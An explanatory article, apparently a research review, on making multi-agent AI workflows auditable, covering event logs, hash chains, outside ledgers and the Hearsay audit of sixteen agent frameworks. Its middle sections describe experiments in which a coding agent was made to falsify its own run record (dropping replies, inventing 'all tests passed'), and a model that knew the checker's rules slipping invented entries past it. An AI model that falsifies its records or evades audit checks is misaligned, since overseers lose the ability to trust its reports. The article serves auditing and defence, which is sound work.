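L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. Eisenach and colleagues proved, for example, that two logs with the same entries give the model the same conversation. Their proofs cover individual checks, and they argue informally that the checks work together in the complete system.

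The L3M experiment measured task completion and didn't test replay or auditing. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when it had a command line and no reviewer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% with the same model. L3M also used about 74% more tokens per successful attempt, which the paper attributes to a lack of tuning. The experiment can't show how much of the difference between the two systems, if any, comes from the log.

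### Which gaps the designs close

| Gap | ESAA | ActiveGraph | L3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers disappear | kept if the orchestrator logs each result, which the dashboard's log did not do | kept | kept, even after a rewind |
| The model's instructions are missing | kept in separate files | part of the logged request | kept, except for short notes |
| A replay needs new model calls | none for the project view | none if every request matches | none to rebuild the conversation |
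| The reason for a decision is unknown | still unknown | still unknown | still unknown |
| A crash hides an outside action | depends on the version | the tool still acts once for real | the request survives, but perhaps not the result |

LangGraph's DeltaChannel also stores changes, but LangGraph uses them to help restore a field, and an operator may delete them once a newer snapshot exists. Fowler notes that either the event log or the current state can be the official record. If it is the log, a developer can discard the state and recompute it. LangGraph starts from the nearest snapshot even if that snapshot disagrees with the stored changes, so an error in it would carry over into every state rebuilt from it. If the log were the official record, a developer could replace the faulty snapshot.

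### Old events and new code

Old events stay in the log after the program that wrote them changes. Suppose the shop adds an approver's name to every "refund approved" event. Older events lack that field, and code that doesn't account for this could treat them as refunds nobody approved. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing* suggests supporting every version of an event or writing separate code for each one, and warns that both are hard to maintain. The third option is to convert the old events, which breaks the rule against changing them.

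ESAA already has this problem. Its two projects used different sets of events. The current software labels some of the dashboard's event names "historical terms" and includes a command that shows how the old names correspond to the new ones.

Rules change as well as formats. Fowler gives the example of a fee that is $10 before 18 November and $15 afterwards. Suppose the shop's `apply` function marks every refund above the current limit as needing human approval. If the shop raises the limit from $250 to $500, the next replay will remove the mark from the disputed $400 refund. The shop could prevent this by making `apply` use the limit in force on each event's date, or by storing the limit in the event.

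### Storage and replay time

An event log stores each change once, so it avoids the quadratic growth of full snapshots. But that growth returns if the log stores the full text of every model request, because each request repeats the conversation so far. L3M avoids this by storing each message once and computing the requests from those messages, so an auditor needs the right version of its software to reproduce them. An organization that expects disputes years later may prefer to store the full requests and pay for the space.

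Replaying a long log takes time. ActiveGraph has no way to shorten its log, so it would process a run of a million events from the beginning. The usual solution is to start from an occasional snapshot, as DeltaChannel does. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent whose state comes from append-only files and which ran for 23 days with one operator. By default, the agent loads up to 30 days of entries at startup and leaves older ones on disk.

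A snapshot saves time without losing history, as long as nobody deletes the events it was built from. ESAA's software archives old events when it shortens the log. It also has a command that clears the whole log after making a backup, so even with an event log, the history depends on who can run commands and delete backups.

### Erasing personal data

An append-only log, by design, makes it difficult for the shop to erase a customer's personal data on request. *GDPR and Data Privacy*, a guide to event-sourced systems, recommends encrypting the data with a separate key for each person. The shop can then destroy that customer's key, which leaves the data in the log but makes it unreadable.

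For the refund, the shop could encrypt the customer's name, address and message, and leave the finding, the amount and the times readable. The accountants could still follow the decision after the shop destroyed the key. But a model may repeat the customer's name in its answer, so the shop would have to encrypt the agents' free text too. Destroying the key would then make the policy agent's stated reason unreadable. It would also prevent any replay that needs the original messages.

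The data also has to disappear from everything the shop computed from the log. *Event Sourcing*, by the software-architecture project arc42, recommends that operators test that the data cannot be recovered from the log, the snapshots or the computed views.

### Actions that never became events

A log is complete only if every action has to go through it. The version of ESAA described in *ESAA-Conversational* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) collects conversations from separate coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Grok. Its log of its own development contained 570 events and included what the user and the agents wrote, but not the agents' tool calls. If the shop used it, the log might contain the approval agent's sentence "I have sent the refund" but no record of the payment call. About 120 of the 570 events also had no agent name.

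The original ESAA is stricter, because agents have no permission to change files directly. The shop could restrict payments in the same way by giving the payment credential only to the program that writes the log. No agent could then pay a customer without adding an event to the log. An employee could still send a refund through the payment service's website, or approve one by email, so the accountants would have to compare the log with the payment service's records.

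Rebuilding a three-agent workflow entirely around events would be a large change. Microsoft warns that moving to or from event sourcing is expensive and that most systems don't justify the complexity. According to arc42, an ordinary audit log is cheaper if the history is needed only for compliance.

The shop could therefore keep LangGraph and add an append-only table for findings, human approvals, payment requests and confirmations. The table would record most of what the accountants need, including the amount paid. Nobody could rebuild the workflow's state from it, and it would not include manual edits to checkpoints unless the editing tool also recorded them there.

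## Can an outsider check a record that the framework wrote itself?

An outsider can check that the record hasn't changed since a certain moment, but not that it was true or complete when the framework wrote it. For that, the outsider needs a second account of the run, from a program the framework doesn't control. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that none kept such an account. They also built one, and comparing it with the frameworks' records exposed nearly all of the false entries and gaps in their tests.

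### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each log entry to all the entries before it. If H is a function that turns data into a hash, *eᵢ* is the *i*th entry and *hᵢ* is its hash, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, put the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place. Three entries from the refund might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer):

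| *i* | Entry | What H receives | *hᵢ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy agent approves $400 | "GENESIS" and entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The approval agent requests a payment of $400 | 7c1e and entry 2 | b904 |
| 3 | The payment service confirms $400 | b904 and entry 3 | 2fd8 |

Suppose an employee later changes the first entry to $40. A program that recalculates the chain gets a35b instead of 7c1e and reports a mismatch at entry 1. If the employee replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 2, because b904 was calculated from 7c1e. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate all three hashes, which changes the last one from 2fd8 to, say, 61ea.

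Anyone with write access to the whole log can do this almost instantly, and the new chain passes every check. An outsider will notice only if they have an earlier copy of 2fd8. They would also need that copy to notice that someone had deleted the last entry, because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. *aiAuthZ*, a system that authorises agents' tool calls and logs them on a separate machine, provides the latest hash on request so that operators can store it elsewhere. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), only a hash stored elsewhere can expose a rewrite of the entire log.

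A digital signature doesn't remove this need. It shows whose key signed the log, but the shop can also sign a rewritten chain if it holds the key.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several places to keep the outside copy. Its own system groups events into batches and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain. With 100 events per batch, this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. The system added a median of 48 microseconds per event and detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the paper's tests. The paper recommends a blockchain only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. The shop could instead send the latest hash to its existing accountants every hour, or use a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time. Entries added since the last copy could still be rewritten without detection.

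### A valid chain of false entries

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's record of its own runs, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a passage the model had never written, saying that every test had passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because a hash can be computed for a false entry as well as a true one. An event log such as ESAA's has the same weakness if the program that runs the agents also writes the log.

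Records can lose content without any sabotage. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In unmodified runs driven by GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 records had gaps of this kind, and 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent were missing.

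A refused call has no effect outside the program, but it shows what the model tried to do. If the shop's framework behaved this way and the approval agent first requested two payments in one reply, the record would contain only the later request for one payment. The accountants would have no reason to suspect a problem with the agent.

Such gaps were uncommon across the study. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with their outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's. But a record with a gap looks as orderly as one without, which makes the gaps hard for an auditor to detect.

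### The audit of sixteen frameworks

The audit looked for a log that an outsider could check against something the framework hadn't written, such as a second program's log or a hash held elsewhere. Each framework could score "present", "partial" or "absent":

| Score | Frameworks | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0 | a log that an outsider can check without trusting the framework |
| Partial | 3 | an append-only audit log that the framework writes itself |
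| Absent | 13 | nothing of this kind |

The three with partial scores were cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness. Only deepseek-harness added a checksum, which it calculated itself.

Most of the sixteen are coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. LangChain's Deep Agents, which is built on LangGraph, was also on the list and scored "absent". AutoGen, MetaGPT and LangGraph itself were not on the list. The auditors accepted only evidence from Deep Agents' own code, so its score does not cover LangGraph's checkpointers. Still, nothing in the saved formats of AutoGen, MetaGPT, LangGraph or Microsoft Agent Framework suggests that they would have scored higher. In all four, the program that runs the agents also writes the state, and Agent Framework's hash covers only the arrangement of the graph.

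Claude Sonnet 5 scored each framework on ten properties. For each property, it read the framework's source code three times, without knowing the study's hypothesis, and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. The majority verdict became the score. A different Claude model then reviewed every "absent" and named files that the first might have overlooked, which led to new readings. A DeepSeek model repeated the whole audit. On whether a framework keeps a log that an outsider can check, it agreed with fifteen of the sixteen scores and gave the remaining framework "partial" instead of "absent".

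Dai and colleagues had committed in advance to 80% agreement between people and the model, but two annotators agreed with it on 26 of 33 scores, or 79%, one score short of the target. They therefore make no claims about the other nine properties. None of the 33 scores covered the log that outsiders can check, so the study's main audit finding rests on two companies' models and the passages they quoted. The finding is still fairly safe, because developers would normally advertise an independent log, and one counterexample in public code would be enough to refute it.

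### What a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor who has only the framework's record can spot falsehoods by reading it closely. They used five coding agents on fourteen programming tasks. In the main set of 140 runs, the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records.

With the records, the three models identified the software fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of the runs, but none did so in more than 17% when given only the final code.

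The readers did much worse at judging the record itself. For 115 of the records, the researchers made a copy with one entry removed, changed or added. Each reader saw the originals and the copies in separate sessions and said whether each record had been altered. Twenty human annotators did the same, with three of them voting on each record.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
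|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini often flagged untouched records as altered, which makes its 85% less impressive. Sonnet 5 was the most useful reader for an auditor because its accusations were usually right, but it missed half of the alterations.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked outright whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the two groups apart. Invented claims about passing tests were easier to catch, and Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 when asked directly.

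The models also overestimated how well their evidence was supported. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark whether anything other than the agent's own words supported each quotation. The share of quotations they marked as supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check of the sources. A shop that uses a model to review the refund record should therefore not rely on the model's own rating of how well supported its conclusions are.

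### A second account, compared line by line

A framework has to call the model and act on the computer it runs on. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these points. One sits between the framework and the model and copies every request and reply. The other logs each process that starts, its exit code (the number a program returns to report success or failure) and every file that changes. Both write to a hash-chained ledger outside the framework, and the latest hash goes to a public timestamping service.

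A program then divides the framework's record into units, each of which is a piece of model text, a tool call's arguments or a tool's output, and compares them with the ledger in both directions. Applied to the refund, the comparison might give:

| Ledger | Framework's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The policy agent's model answers "refuse" | no entry | omission |
| The policy agent's model answers "approve $400" | "approve $400" | match |
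| The approval agent's model requests a payment of $400 | a payment request for $40 | changed entry |
| no entry | The policy agent writes "a manager has confirmed" | invented entry |

The comparison is mechanical because the model readers became no better at naming the fault when Dai and colleagues gave them the ledger along with the record.

The researchers tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions:

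| Test | False records or alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | none of 28 |
| Main runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| New runs driven by DeepSeek, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exemptions named in advance |
| New runs driven by GPT-5.5, with every rule fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | none of 84 |

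The DeepSeek row has two figures because the researchers tested the program with two lists of exemptions. It needs exemptions because a framework legitimately writes some text that never passes between it and the model. This text is most often the last tool output of a run, which doesn't need to be sent back to the model. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the program wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. They added more exemptions after reading those records, which reduced the number to one, so the lower figure isn't a fair measure of false alarms.

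In the GPT-5.5 test, the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before the first run. The search for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. The rules were still strict enough to catch mismatches, since the program flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task.

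This test covered three of the five coding agents. Dai and colleagues later extended it to the other two, where the program found 52 of 56 alterations. It found five of those 52 only after the researchers corrected how their scoring script read one agent's database.

### What the ledger can miss

The last tool output of a run is one weak point, because the ledger holds only the exit code of the process that produced it unless the framework sends the output back to the model. The search for invented entries also ignores the prompts that the framework writes. A model that knew the rules got 35 of 100 invented entries past the original program. After a one-line repair to the program, none of the model's 50 new attempts succeeded.

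A framework could also put the same false information in both the model's input and the record. In one experiment, the framework reported to both that a failed test had passed, so the false result appeared in the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where this happened. In the shop, a framework could similarly send the approval agent "payment sent" after the payment service had refused the payment. Only a log from outside the conversation, such as the payment service's own, could expose that false message.

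The ledger needs to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The version in the study took 2.78 times as much, because two of the agents rewrite their whole record at every step and the recorder kept each version. Passing the model calls through the recorder added roughly a millisecond to each call.

All of this evidence comes from programming tasks that took no longer than seven minutes, on systems run by a single operator. A refund workflow has fewer files and processes to observe, and its important actions happen on other companies' servers. The recorder for model traffic should work much the same in a refund workflow, but the shop would need a different recorder for payments.

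### Checking an action before it happens

Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool from the same research group that could do part of this work. Aegis checks each tool call against the operator's rules before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, arguments and output, the time and the decision, and it signs the entries and links them in a hash chain.

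Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls, and the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds in fewer than 1% of them. A model call usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the added delay is no reason to omit such a check. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It works with 14 agent frameworks.

With a check like this, the $400 refund would wait for a manager because it exceeds the $250 limit, and the log would show the wait and the manager's answer. But Aegis records the agent that made the call more reliably than the agents whose findings led to it. It also receives calls through code that developers add to the framework, so a payment that bypassed that code would probably leave no entry.

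Nian and colleagues also report that a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept input from a model without checking it. The findings are only indirect evidence about audit records, but they bear on whether to trust a framework's own log, since someone who takes control of the framework may also control what it logs. Both measurements come from the group's own tools, and the scan did not cover AutoGen, MetaGPT or LangGraph.

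### A ledger for the refund

Before adding any logs, the shop should decide what the logs have to prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person approves our large refunds" does not meet this standard. A version that does might be: "For every refund above 250 dollars that the agents paid in November 2026, the login system holds an earlier approval for the same order and amount, as version 3 of the refund policy requires."

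Four programs could supply the evidence:

| Writer | What it records | What the accountants learn |
|---|---|---|
| A recorder between the framework and the models | every request and reply | the rules and facts each model received, and its answer |
| A payment gateway, which alone holds the payment credential | each request, with the order number and amount | what the approval agent asked for |
| The login system | the manager's name, the order, the amount and the time | whether a person approved these exact terms |
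| The payment service | the money it sent | what the shop paid |

The recorder would capture the policy agent's full prompt, the most persistent omission from the frameworks' saved state. If each agent had its own credential, the recorder could also identify the caller without relying on the name in a message. But it would capture an order record only as the framework passed it on, so the accountants might also need the order database's own log.

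They could then compare these logs with LangGraph's checkpoints. A refusal that appears only in the recorder's log means the checkpoints are incomplete. If the gateway logged two payments and the checkpoints contain only one, an action was probably repeated, as in Khan's tests.

The claim about approvals is easier to disprove than to support. One $400 payment without a matching approval contradicts it, provided the approval log is complete. To support it, the accountants must match every payment on a complete list to an approval. If the login system lost its log for the hour in question, they should report "undecidable" rather than a violation. Zhao and colleagues prove, for a simple model of such audits, that signing or chaining the agents' own log is never enough to support such a claim. If the log omits a forbidden payment, its entries and hashes are the same as if the payment had never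 happened. The method is still untested, and the paper's worked example, about an agent that emails documents, is invented.

The shop must also decide what happens when a log fails. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), existing systems for recording agents don't measure how complete their logs remain when a dependency fails. Open Policy Agent, a tool that checks requests against rules, keeps its decision log in memory before uploading it and discards the oldest entries when space runs out. The gateway should store its log entry before paying a refund, and refuse to pay if it can't. An outage would then delay some refunds, which is easier to put right than an unrecorded payment.

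There is no settled format for these records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log for agents, and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for their conversations. Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

### Who should hold it

The people who run the agents should not be able to change the ledger. For a dispute inside the shop, it may be enough if the finance department controls the ledger and developers can add entries but not edit or delete them. The framework should also be able to reach the models and the payment service only through the recorder and the gateway. Dai and colleagues enforced this for model traffic in the GPT-5.5 runs, and no connection bypassed the recorder.

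If the customer is accusing the shop itself, the finance department is no longer independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log in the operator's own domain "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". The external accountants could hold the latest hashes, which would stop the shop from rewriting old entries unnoticed but would not reveal entries it never made. A neutral company could run the whole ledger, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest for systems that span several organisations. That company would then hold customers' messages, so the shop would need to limit who can read them and log each time someone does.

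A log stored with another company isn't independent if the same program still writes it. For example, LangChain's servers can hold the shop's LangSmith traces, but the shop's own program sends them, so any call it doesn't report won't appear there.

The model provider and the payment service each write their own record of what they received, separate from the framework's. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs with the other two agents, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. The copies may also expire before a dispute begins, so the shop would have to export them soon after each payment or have the accountants do it.
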